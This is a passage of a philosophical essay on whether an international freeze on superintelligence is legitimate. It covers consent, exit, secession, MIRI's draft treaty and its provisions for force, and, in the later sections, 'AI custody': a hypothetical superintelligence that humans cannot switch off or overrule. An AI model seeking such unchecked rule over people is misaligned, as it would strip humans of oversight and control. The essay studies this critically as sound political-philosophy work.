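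He accepts that states may break rules they never agreed to, but says a rule that is sometimes broken can still be better than no rule. Soldiers commit war crimes in most wars, yet the prohibition is worth having if they commit fewer because of it. This is a good argument for most laws, but a weaker one for a freeze that one hold-out could defeat.

Guzman describes two ways of getting reluctant states to agree. In the first, some states change the situation so that the reluctant ones can no longer keep what they have by refusing. In the 1970s, British boats were catching cod near Iceland, and Britain had little reason to accept limits. Iceland claimed a zone of 50 miles and then 200, cut British fishing lines, and ignored a ruling against it by the International Court of Justice. Dozens of other countries claimed 200 miles too. By 1982 the old freedom to fish was largely gone, and states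 agreed to a treaty that recognized the kind of zone Iceland had broken the law to establish.

States can also write a treaty that binds nobody unless everyone joins. No state could then benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself. This would address Bessent's complaint that America can't pause because China won't. But a government that preferred a race to a freeze could block the treaty by staying out.

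Guzman criticizes consent and wants states to give more weight to non-binding rules from international organizations and courts, but he doesn't propose a world legislature. A non-binding limit on AI might influence cautious governments, but the cloning declaration suggests it would do little to stop a determined one.

His argument also depends on adding up gains and losses across countries. A freeze that did more good than harm in total would pass his efficiency test even if Dovia lost 200,000 people and received nothing. He says that suitable payments can in principle make such a change benefit everybody, but the other countries would have to make those payments only if Dovia's consent were required. Otherwise, Dovia would have to rely on their generosity.

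Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, sets out a related defense, that consent protects states from paternalism. Without it, foreigners could impose rules on a country for its own good, which its government can usually judge better. This is a strong reason not to force Dovia to protect itself, but it doesn't apply to risks that Dovia would impose on its neighbors.

Pavel thinks requiring a state's consent to every rule can undermine the independence that consent is supposed to protect. A state is independent only if others respect its borders and leave it to govern itself. If every state could opt out of those duties, no state would be secure. She therefore wants some basic rules to bind all states, whether or not they agree.

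Dovia can't object to every rule that binds states without their consent, because it relies on the prohibition of aggression, a peremptory norm that would protect it even from a neighbor that rejected the rule. But that same prohibition limits what anyone may do to enforce a freeze. Even if Aldova and its allies had a strong moral case for stopping Dovia, they couldn't lawfully bomb the data center unless the Security Council authorized it or they had a valid claim of self-defense. The Council could also do something legal that would be hard to call legitimate, such as ordering Dovia to close the data center while the Council's five permanent members kept their own running.

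## Must dissenters be free to stay out, leave or secede?

People put up with rules they dislike from clubs, churches and employers partly because they can leave. If Dovia cannot veto a freeze, it might at least expect to be free to leave it. Many political theorists think the freedom to leave does much to make a group's rules legitimate, so a freeze that nobody can leave needs other ways to protect dissenters.

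### Why the freedom to leave matters

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argues that unhappy members of a group can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and nobody remains to press for improvement. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways' most demanding customers switched to trucks and rail service stayed poor.

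Nozick gives exit a larger role. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a framework in which people may found any kind of community and anyone may leave. A community may impose rules that a state may not, because its members chose those rules and can go elsewhere. He admits that real communities affect one another and would need ways to settle disputes, and that a central authority might have to stop one from attacking another.

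The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has a similar view. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he compares associations to islands in a sea, as Norton (2021) explains in the review *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. Each association sets and enforces its own rules, and people who won't comply leave or face exclusion. The society as a whole is liberal because people can form associations and move between them, even if some are strict.

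The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right to leave may do little for the people who most need it. A girl whose parents take her out of school and arrange an early marriage may have no money or qualifications to start again with. She could also lose her family and everything familiar if she left. By Hirschman's reasoning, her complaints will also have little influence, because everyone knows she can't leave. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, likewise argue that a group's members must be capable of leaving, and that it isn't enough for the group to refrain from keeping them by force.

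How hard it is to leave a group depends partly on people outside it. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that the nature of a right of exit depends on the society a person would enter. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, criticizes scholars for neglecting the state's role in making some members of minority groups vulnerable. A state leaving a freeze would face the same problem, because the countries that wanted it to stay would largely decide the conditions it faced outside.

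### Leaving the treaty but not the rule

Someone who resigns from a church is no longer a member and no longer bound by its rules. A freeze can let states give up membership, but it can't release them from the rules. Dovia could give up its seat, stop paying dues and denounce the treaty, but if it were also free to train a superintelligence, its departure might defeat the freeze.

The theories of exit don't clearly support Dovia here. Kukathas's islands can govern themselves because what happens on one mostly doesn't affect the others, and even Nozick's framework has an authority to restrain aggressors. If Dovia builds something that could kill people on every island, it can't object when the others interfere. People who believe in a right to exit can therefore consistently hold Dovia to the rule, but they can't then treat its continued membership as a sign that it accepts the rule.

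Developing a technology can also leave dissenters without an exit. If Mara builds a superintelligence, Ivo can't escape its effects by moving to another country.

### Could a people secede to build it?

Suppose 3 million of the 4 million people in Teral, a province of Aldova, oppose the freeze. Their leaders propose to make Teral independent and reopen its AI laboratories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes a permission to secede from a claim-right to secede, which also obliges others not to interfere. Teral needs the claim-right, because if it had only the permission, Aldova might do nothing wrong by stopping it.

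Allen Buchanan, who wrote with Keohane on global institutions, thinks a group may secede without the state's agreement only as a last resort against grave injustice. His main grounds are large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and persistent violation of agreements on self-government. A freeze that followed a fair referendum is none of these. Teral would have a better case if Aldova had promised it control over scientific research and repeatedly broken the promise. A minority whom Beresk's dictator was massacring would have an even stronger case, but their right to escape the massacre wouldn't include a right to build a technology that endangered everyone else.

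The philosopher Michel Seymour partly disagrees with Buchanan in *Secession as a remedial right* (2007). He accepts that nations may secede unilaterally only to remedy an injustice, but says they also have a general right to self-determination. If Teral is a nation, that right might entitle it to its own courts and schools within Aldova, but it is hard to see how it would entitle Teral to a superintelligence.

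The philosopher Christopher Wellman is much more permissive. He thinks a region may secede even if it has suffered no injustice, as long as a majority there votes for it and both the new state and the remaining one could function well. Teral could probably meet these conditions. But Wellman compares secession to divorce, in which a rich spouse may leave but may still owe the other support. Similarly, Teral could leave Aldova and still owe it protection from danger. Independence would change who enforced the freeze in Teral, but it wouldn't give anyone there a right to break it.

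The encyclopedia entry argues that existing theories of secession give too little weight to risk. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, but Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia sparked a genocidal conflict. If a secession is likely to cause massive violence, outsiders have no duty to stand aside, so the group has no claim-right to secede. Even victims of extreme injustice might have no such right if their secession would trigger a nuclear holocaust. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes, this reasoning applies strongly to Teral, because the danger would come from what it was seceding to do.

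In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court advised that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally under either the Canadian constitution or international law. But if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to secede in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate with them in good faith, though neither side could dictate the result. On that model, such a vote in Teral would oblige Aldova to discuss independence, and Aldova could reasonably ask Teral to keep the freeze as part of the deal.

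Some new states have accepted a deal like this. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three agreed to give them up, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise by seizing Crimea in 2014, so Teral would be wise to ask for more than promises.

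### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up those weapons by joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Its duties are unequal. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they or their predecessors tested them before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In exchange, the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament, and everyone may use nuclear technology peacefully. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes nuclear power as a sort of compensation for the states that gave up the bomb. Those states got access to nuclear power, but the five still have their weapons more than half a century later.

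The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Indian officials called the treaty's unequal treatment of states "nuclear apartheid". After India's first test in 1974, countries that sold nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict their exports. Staying out of the treaty limited India's access to nuclear imports, but in 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction at America's urging. How long a country outside the treaty faces such restrictions can depend on whether a great power wants good relations with it.

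Members of the NPT may also leave. They must give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have jeopardized their country's "supreme interests", but each state decides for itself whether this has happened. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only the one remaining day of notice was needed. Governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, and according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the UN doesn't recognize it as legitimate. The Security Council still imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, so announcing its withdrawal didn't free the country from punishment.

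Leaving out a withdrawal clause would make it harder for states to quit a freeze. Under the Vienna Convention, a state normally can't leave a treaty that lacks one unless all the other parties agree or the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal. But Finke argues that governments will want a way out because their view of AI may change quickly, and that a treaty which takes away too much sovereignty makes cheating more likely. A withdrawal clause can also persuade hesitant countries to join, as Allen Buchanan says of secession clauses in constitutions.

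Finke recommends letting members withdraw from an agreement to limit AI on four months' notice. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build, so if a rival outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. That would make the agreement less frightening to join, but it also assumes that members should respond to one hold-out by restarting the race.

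### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, offers the most detailed example of how a freeze might treat countries that leave or stay out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in an inspected facility.

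An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. It would appoint the head of the technical staff, settle disputes and amend the treaty. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them. Its own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. Dovia could join the treaty and find a year later that the United States and China had extended the treaty to cover work that Dovia had expected to continue.

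Here is how the draft compares with the NPT:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the dangerous thing | Five states | Nobody |
| Amendments | Need a majority that includes the five, and bind only states that ratify them | Need only the council's agreement, and bind every party |
| Notice for leaving | 3 months | 12 months |
| What the treaty makes a leaver give up | Nothing | Large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |
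| States that never join | Not bound | Denied AI chips and exposed to force |

The draft limits what countries may do more fairly than the NPT, since its training limits also apply to the United States and China. But it divides decision-making power much less equally. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both council members, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The two would use their intelligence agencies to check on each other, and the draft forbids each to obstruct the other's. Dovia has no spy satellites, so it would have to trust the two council members.

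The paper says this arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement would work without the United States and China, and a small council can adapt quickly as the technology changes. Those are good reasons to give both countries a veto, but weaker reasons to deny everyone else a vote.

A party can cite extraordinary events as grounds for leaving, as in the NPT. During the 12-month notice period, it must show that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves, by placing its large chip clusters under the council's control or permanently disabling them. The paper acknowledges that these conditions go beyond those its authors found in earlier treaties.

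There is a strong technical reason to restrict withdrawal. By one estimate, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit, while 100,000 of them running at the same efficiency would take less than three hours. A country that kept a large data center could therefore break the limit within hours of the inspectors leaving, and no period of notice would help much.

Even so, the right to leave would be worth little to Dovia. It would lose its data center, receive no payment under the withdrawal article, and still be unable to train the AI it wanted. The clause would be much harder to apply to the United States. If it withdrew, it would have to surrender its chips while China was perhaps the only other country on the council. It would surely refuse, and nobody could safely force it.

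### Pressure on countries that stay out

A country that never joined would be little better off. The draft bars non-parties from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and parties would by default refuse to sell them any. In a separate post about hold-outs, MIRI also suggests banning imports of their AI services and sabotaging prohibited research. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest, so Mara couldn't escape the freeze by taking a job in a country outside it.

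MIRI would also offer rewards for joining, including access to the members' computers and, for poorer countries, technical help. It points out that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. If those places and China cooperated, it thinks outsiders would find it very hard to build state-of-the-art AI hardware themselves. Force might then rarely be necessary.

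Refusing to sell chips looks like a fair use of the freedom that Kukathas defends, since nobody has to trade with Dovia. But Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how a large group that shuns one family, and anyone who won't join in, can create something like apartheid even though each member is only choosing whom to associate with. The coalition would come close to this if it punished third countries for selling chips to Dovia. It could defend that pressure as necessary for safety, but not as merely a choice not to trade.

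This pressure also makes it doubtful that countries would join voluntarily. If Dovia signs because it would otherwise lose its chips and might face an attack, its signature is poor evidence that it accepts American and Chinese control.

### Force against hold-outs

The draft's most controversial article authorizes "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state, whether a party or not, is trying to develop superintelligence or imminently intends to, any party may act to prevent it. That party should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but may then carry out cyberattacks, seize chips or use military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The attacker must also publicly explain what it is doing and when it will stop.

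The trigger for these actions is broad, because the draft treats any unauthorized AI development that exceeds its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-party that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, perhaps to translate medical records, could therefore become a legitimate target. This presumption makes evasion harder, because nobody can prove what a developer secretly intends, but it also means a country could be attacked over a system that nobody thinks could kill anyone.

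Yudkowsky and Soares defend the use of force in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, since its own people would die too. If one tried anyway, they argue, saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if that country escalated. They want the threat to be clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. The draft treaty's commentary adds that stating the threat in an explicit article, rather than leaving it unspoken, makes it possible to include safeguards against misuse.

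This argument is hard to resist if building superintelligence anywhere would almost certainly kill everyone. But Dovia's parliament doesn't believe it would, and neither do most of the experts in the surveys described earlier. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent may understand Yudkowsky and Soares and still disagree with them.

One objection to this kind of enforcement comes from sovereign equality, the principle in the UN Charter that every member state has the same legal standing. The draft says its parties won't treat Protective Actions as aggression. They can waive their own complaints, but not Dovia's. The Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and it allows force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend self-defense to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI isn't an armed attack at all. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft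 of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says its authors are not well versed in international law, so they might well accept changes here. The veto makes the Charter itself unequal, but Dovia at least agreed to the Charter when it joined the UN.

Another objection comes from the ethics of preventive war, which is an attack intended to stop a threat that isn't yet imminent. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first only if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. Dovia doesn't intend to injure anyone. Supporters of the draft could reply that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might kill people without anyone deciding to attack. That is a reasonable exception to Walzer's first condition, but it makes the case for an attack depend entirely on a disputed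 forecast. The philosopher David Luban warns in *Preventive War* (2004) that a general permission to attack on forecasts would make war too common, because rivals could each cite the other's growing strength as a reason to strike.

Preventive attacks can also backfire. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret weapons program. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for the enforcement they want. The following month, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. An attack on an AI project might gain valuable time, but it could lead other countries to hide theirs.

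The risk is greatest if the hold-out has nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack on its data centers would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point but carry a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. On average, the attack would save 80 million lives and cost 50 million. If it reduced the risk of extinction by only half a point, it would save 40 million and cost 50 million. Nobody can estimate these chances accurately enough to tell the two cases apart. (Counting future generations would favor attacking, but the estimates would be just as uncertain.)

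### What could replace exit?

Since a freeze can't let dissenters escape its central rule, it should protect them in other ways. Hirschman's work suggests that people who can't leave need a stronger voice, but the draft gives most countries neither a way to leave nor a stronger voice. They can attend a review conference every three years, but they have no power to change anything there.

Giving the other parties votes would help. They could elect some of the council's members, and permanent new restrictions could require a majority of all parties as well as American and Chinese consent. This needn't slow the response to an emergency, because the draft already lets the head of the technical staff tighten the main limits immediately for 30 days. The United States and China might resist sharing power, but countries with a real say would have less reason to shelter a secret laboratory. A vote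 would still give Dovia only limited protection, because it could be outvoted every time.

Countries could also be allowed to follow the treaty's safety rules without accepting its council's authority. The draft's commentary mentions that Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate agreement, and suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan under the new treaty. Dovia should have the same option. If it kept to the training limits and admitted inspectors, it could keep its chips without accepting whatever the council decided later. This would be the closest thing to exit that a freeze could safely offer.

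Compensation could cover some of what dissenters lose. If Dovia had to disable a data center, the coalition should pay for it, in line with Nozick's Principle of Compensation. But the payment alone wouldn't provide tuberculosis diagnoses. Sharing the benefits of permitted AI would do more for Dovian patients, and the coalition shouldn't require Dovia to sign the treaty to receive them. The draft would initially let non-parties rent supervised chips over the internet, though the authors say members could ban this too. A ban on medical uses would be hard to justify, since the inspectors could already see what the chips were doing.

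A narrower freeze would leave dissenters with fewer restrictions to escape. Many scientists would especially resent the draft's restrictions on research into better training methods, which extend even to teaching. The stated reason for these restrictions is that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations could match what takes 10^24 today, and 16 H100s could complete it in about a week. If the treaty left research free, it would therefore have to control smaller and smaller computers. Some dissenters would rather have their computers inspected than their ideas censored, and they should have a say in that choice.

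The use of force most needs independent review. Under the draft, the council would review each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against their own attacks. The independent panel that could judge Dovia's refusal should review attacks too, beforehand if there is time. If the panel found that the target had posed no serious threat, the attacker should have to pay for the damage and compensate the families of anyone it killed.

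## Are dissenters under a freeze in the same position as humans ruled by an AI?

People who want a freeze because superintelligence might kill everyone may also fear AI custody, a future in which humans survive but an AI they can't overrule decides what they may do. Many people would call it a disaster if such an AI kept everyone safe and fed but forbade them advanced science and economic growth. Mara could ask why it is acceptable for some humans to do the same to others.

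The two positions may differ partly because one ban is broader than the other. A limit on training AI leaves Mara free to study biology or design bridges, whereas the AI in this story forbids nearly all new science. But this difference doesn't help supporters of general relinquishment, or explain what would be wrong with an AI that enforced only the narrow limit. To see whether it matters who rules, we have to compare humans and an AI enforcing the same ban.

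### Three rulers and one ban

Imagine three worlds in which nobody may train an AI above a certain size and everything else is legal.

In the accountable freeze, an assembly elected by the world's people sets the limit. The limit lapses after ten years unless a new vote renews it, and independent courts hear complaints. No institution like this exists, and the example represents the best that human rule might offer.

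In the great-power freeze, the governments of Aldova and Beresk jointly set the limit and enforce it everywhere, much like the two-state council in MIRI's draft treaty.

In AI custody, somebody has already built a superintelligence, and it enforces the limit. Nobody can switch it off or change its instructions.

| | Accountable freeze | Great-power freeze | AI custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Everyone, including officials | Everyone on paper, but the two governments inspect themselves | All humans, but not the AI |
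| Status relative to the rulers | Equal | Unequal for nearly everyone | Unequal for everyone |
| Vote | One per person | Aldovans only, through their own elections | None |
| Ways to contest a decision | Courts, newspapers, protests | Appeals to the two governments | Whatever the AI permits |
| Prospect of reversal | A vote every ten years | Whenever both governments agree | Whenever the AI chooses, if ever |
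| Access to the rulers' reasons | Public, apart from dangerous details | Mostly secret | Perhaps beyond human understanding |
| What remains legal | Everything else | Everything else | Everything else |

AI custody treats humans more equally than one might expect. An Aldovan minister could protect a favorite laboratory under the great-power freeze, but the AI would make Beresk's dictator obey the limit like everyone else.

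The last row is the same in all three worlds today, but that might change. The assembly would have to defend a ban on medical AI in public before adopting one. The two governments could agree to a ban in private, and the AI could impose one without consulting anyone.

### Power that nobody can check

A gentle AI that did nothing except enforce the limit would still dominate the people under it, as a kindly colonial governor would. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the similar example of an employer who could fire someone for speaking about politics but chooses not to. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already infringe people's freedom from domination. Legislators can at least regulate the companies that run those algorithms, but they couldn't regulate an AI that nobody can overrule.

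Not every restriction is domination. Pettit is concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, which everyone must be able to exercise at once. Building a superintelligence probably isn't one of them, since Mara's project might kill everyone else, so the ban itself may not be what is wrong with AI custody. The greater problem is that a ruler strong enough to enforce the ban could also take away every other liberty, and nobody could stop it. A dissenter under a human freeze should therefore ask what the enforcers could do to her if they wanted to, as well as what they forbid.

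Pettit says a state could dominate its citizens if it could stop them from leaving, single people out, or impose whatever general laws it liked. In all three worlds, nobody can leave. Pettit thinks that having to live under some state is a historical necessity, not a sign of any particular state's power. Supporters of a freeze can't say the same about a system they would build on purpose, so they have even more reason to limit its other powers.

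Independent courts that apply general, published laws can stop officials from singling people out. Only the accountable freeze has such courts. Aldova and Beresk could promise to treat every country alike, but no court could hold them to it if they decided that only Corra's laboratories were dangerous. The AI might follow its own rules more faithfully than any judge, but only because it chose to. Elections and the right to contest decisions limit which general laws a ruler can impose, and only the accountable freeze gives these to everyone.

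On Pettit's view, Corrans under the great-power freeze have the same kind of complaint as humans in AI custody. The Corrans' complaint is probably less serious, since the two governments can quarrel and Aldova's can lose an election. Neither the freeze's benefits nor the AI's wisdom would answer the complaint. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits, but argues that only people's control over the state protects them from domination.

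The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that if the world's people can control the assembly, perhaps they dominate Mara themselves. Pettit replies that some groups can make any plan that serves their goals, while others can only carry out plans that someone has already made. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't enable them to jointly attack cyclists. Voters who could only renew the limit or let it lapse would be like the drivers. A council that can amend its own treaty is much freer to make plans, and a superintelligence is freer still. Pettit's reply is convincing for a body with a narrow job, but it becomes weaker with each new power the body acquires.

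For Pettit, a group dominates others only if it already exists and knows what it can do. Aldova and Beresk would create such a group by building a joint inspectorate with the right to use force. Aldova might point out that powerful countries could join forces against Corra even without a freeze, but until they did, they would be only a possible threat.

### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, gives a different account of what is wrong with rule by others. He thinks people object above all to inferiority, which means standing below someone else in a hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can stand above or below one another, and that ranking someone below a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". People can still be inferior to a state's officials, because the state consists of other people.

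Taken literally, this implies that a dissenter who minds humiliation more than restriction might prefer AI custody to the great-power freeze. Under the freeze, Mara stands below the ministers who decide what she may do. In AI custody no person decides, so she has no superior and is the ministers' equal.

If the AI secretly took orders from its developer, she would be wrong to prefer AI rule, because she would be living under a human dictator who used the AI as an extremely capable police force.

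Kolodny's theory might still cover an AI that takes orders from nobody. It makes little sense to compare a person's rank with a committee's, but an AI that talked to Mara every day, granted some of her requests and expected obedience would be much more like a king than a committee. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. A machine that behaved like the dominant member of the group could easily trigger that dislike, though this wouldn't prove that the dislike was justified.

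Inferiority isn't the only possible complaint, since a person owned by a machine would hardly be freer than one owned by another human. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though he finds inferiority the more obvious wrong.

Kolodny lists conditions that make human rulers' unequal power more tolerable. It helps if the power is temporary, covers only part of life, or is easy to escape. It also helps if officials act only for impersonal reasons, obey their own rules, answer to the people they govern, and give everyone an equal chance to influence them. The accountable freeze could meet nearly all of these conditions, but nobody could escape it. The great-power freeze would meet few of them, even if its inspectors were polite.

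Pettit thinks this account asks too little of the powerful because, as he reads it, they could end someone's subordination just by behaving well. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has legal power over her. If he had goodwill toward her and regretted that power, she would no longer count as his subordinate on this account, although the law would still leave her at his mercy. A kind AI could spare humans humiliation in the same way. This is a good reason to include domination in the comparison, since a ruler that chooses to treat people as equals can stop doing so.

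### Would a wise AI be a better ruler?

Someone who judges governments only by their results might prefer AI custody to any human freeze. Suppose human inspectors would miss enough secret projects to leave a 10 percent chance of extinction, while the AI would leave only a 1 percent chance. With 8 billion people alive, AI custody would save 720 million lives on average, which can seem much more important than a vote on training limits.

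In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that legitimacy depends on both procedures and results. He points out that cruelty to witnesses might produce more accurate decisions, but it still wouldn't be a legitimate way to gather evidence. He also denies that a fair procedure is enough however bad its results are. On his view, the 720 million lives count heavily in the AI's favor but don't settle whether it may rule.

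In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be, but denies that this entitles them to make it. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what you should eat without having the right to control your diet.

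The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better reason for ruling others than "because there are more of us". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks numbers alone justify majority rule, but Estlund doesn't think that. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he agrees that majorities boss people too, and says that bosses can be legitimate. He requires a claim to know best to be generally acceptable, though it needn't convince everyone. An AI could meet this condition only if it gave people good grounds to believe in its wisdom.

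The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy by arguing that ignorant and irrational voters have no right to rule other people, which doesn't require him to show that experts do. Caplan praises this argument in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Mara could use it against a majority that voted for a freeze in a panic. But even if the argument took away the majority's authority, it wouldn't give that authority to an AI.

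Estlund (2019), who takes large differences in competence seriously, says in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that democracy makes people's subjection to others symmetrical rather than ending it, so that nobody has a legal power over you that you don't also have over them. Landa and Pevnick (2019) caution that a defense of direct democracy on these grounds doesn't automatically extend to representative government, where a few people hold office. The elected assembly isn't perfectly symmetrical either, but any Corran may run for it, whereas no human could ever run for the AI's position.

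Yet parents have power over small children that the children don't have over them. Estlund thinks it can be right to interfere with someone below a threshold of competence if that would prevent serious mistakes, and he asks whether this could also justify rule by the wise. A superintelligence might surpass adults by more than adults surpass children. But Estlund says that being wiser isn't enough to justify interfering. Someone competent to decide keeps the right to do so, even if somebody else would decide better.

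Supporters of a freeze may find this threshold awkward, because they presumably think people are in danger of making a fatal mistake about superintelligence. That danger would be a reason to take this one decision away from individual developers, which a human institution could also do, but not a reason to let an AI decide everything else. Parents are also supposed to raise children who can eventually manage without them, and an AI that permanently forbade science would prevent humans from ever becoming independent.

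### Reasons that people can check

Danaher also worries about decisions that people can't understand. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which computer algorithms shape how people take part in decisions. He says he doesn't mean a machine takeover, but much of his argument applies to one even more strongly. He thinks legitimate procedures must let people participate and understand what is happening. He describes an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. When a government uses force, he argues, people need to know more than the general purpose of its system, and must be able to examine and criticize the factors behind its decisions.

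Suppose the AI bans a new kind of chip and tells Mara that the chip would eventually lead to a catastrophe. If the full explanation is a million pages of mathematics that no human can follow, neither she nor anyone she trusts can check it. Inspectors in the accountable freeze would keep some of their reasons secret, because publishing them all might teach people how to build what they had banned. But they could let a Corran scientist read the file and tell the court if their reasons were nonsense.

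A good track record might make up for some of this, as Raz's account of authority suggests. But Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Raz's test still requires that people can judge the record. An AI could easily show that it had cured a disease, but showing that a banned chip would have led to a catastrophe would be much harder, since the catastrophe never happened.

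Rost considers a milder case than AI custody, in which a superintelligence has only a limited role in government. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. A superintelligence doesn't fit that assumption, and Rost finds structural failures on four of the paper's six tests. Better institutions might keep the AI within its limited role and help the arrangement withstand stress. But Rost thinks no design could fix the other failures without new political theory, because people couldn't follow the AI's reasons and could never match its abilities. If a limited role has these problems, AI custody is in a worse position.

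Rost also warns that safeguards that normally work separately would start to fail together. Suppose a court, a parliament, an auditor and a newspaper each miss half of an inspectorate's abuses. Only about 6 percent of the abuses escape all four if their mistakes are independent, but half escape if all four miss the same ones because nobody understands what the ruler is doing.

A human freeze could develop the same problem if its enforcers used AI to choose which data centers to raid. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones, where a human may have to order each strike, may only watch and be able to intervene, or may have no part in it. But he doubts that human review is enough, because the reviewers may not understand the system, and if only a few experts do, everyone else depends on them. Suppose a Corran laboratory could reopen only by proving that an incomprehensible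 program had made a mistake. Its staff would be close to AI custody even if every inspector were human. Danaher doesn't want to abandon such programs, since they can, for example, find tax evaders whom officials would miss. Enforcers could use them for tips, but should have to show a court evidence that people can understand before closing anything.

### What is a losing vote worth?

Mara might reply that her vote would hardly protect her. If the rest of the world always outvotes Corra, she lives under other people's decisions just as surely as she would under the AI's.

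Voters can have equal influence under Kolodny's formal test even if one of them never decides a result. According to Pettit, the test is met if each person's vote would be equally likely to decide the result, supposing every pattern of other votes were equally likely. With three voters, yours decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens in half of the possible patterns. The same is true for the other two, so all three have equal influence. But if the other two always vote together, your vote never decides the result. Kolodny admits that his assumption about voting patterns is unrealistic.

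For a persistent minority, a vote therefore isn't enough to distinguish the accountable freeze from AI custody. Mara's other rights matter more, because a court can overturn an unlawful order against her even if most voters dislike her, and she can try to persuade some of those voters to change sides.

Pettit's tough-luck test is useful here because it doesn't require officials to have pure motives. If the official who closes Mara's laboratory hates Corrans, but any fair official would have had to close it under the same rules, Mara has had bad luck. But if the assembly lowers the limit each year to just below the size of Corra's largest computer, she has good reason to think the rules themselves are hostile.

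These protections could also fail. The majority might appoint all the judges and forbid the research that could prove Mara right. She would then have little more influence than a human in AI custody, and the main remaining advantage of human rule would be that it might end.

### Is AI custody harder to end?

Human rulers die, quarrel and run out of money. They also depend on soldiers and engineers who may stop cooperating. A superintelligence with its own robots and power stations might not need anyone's help.

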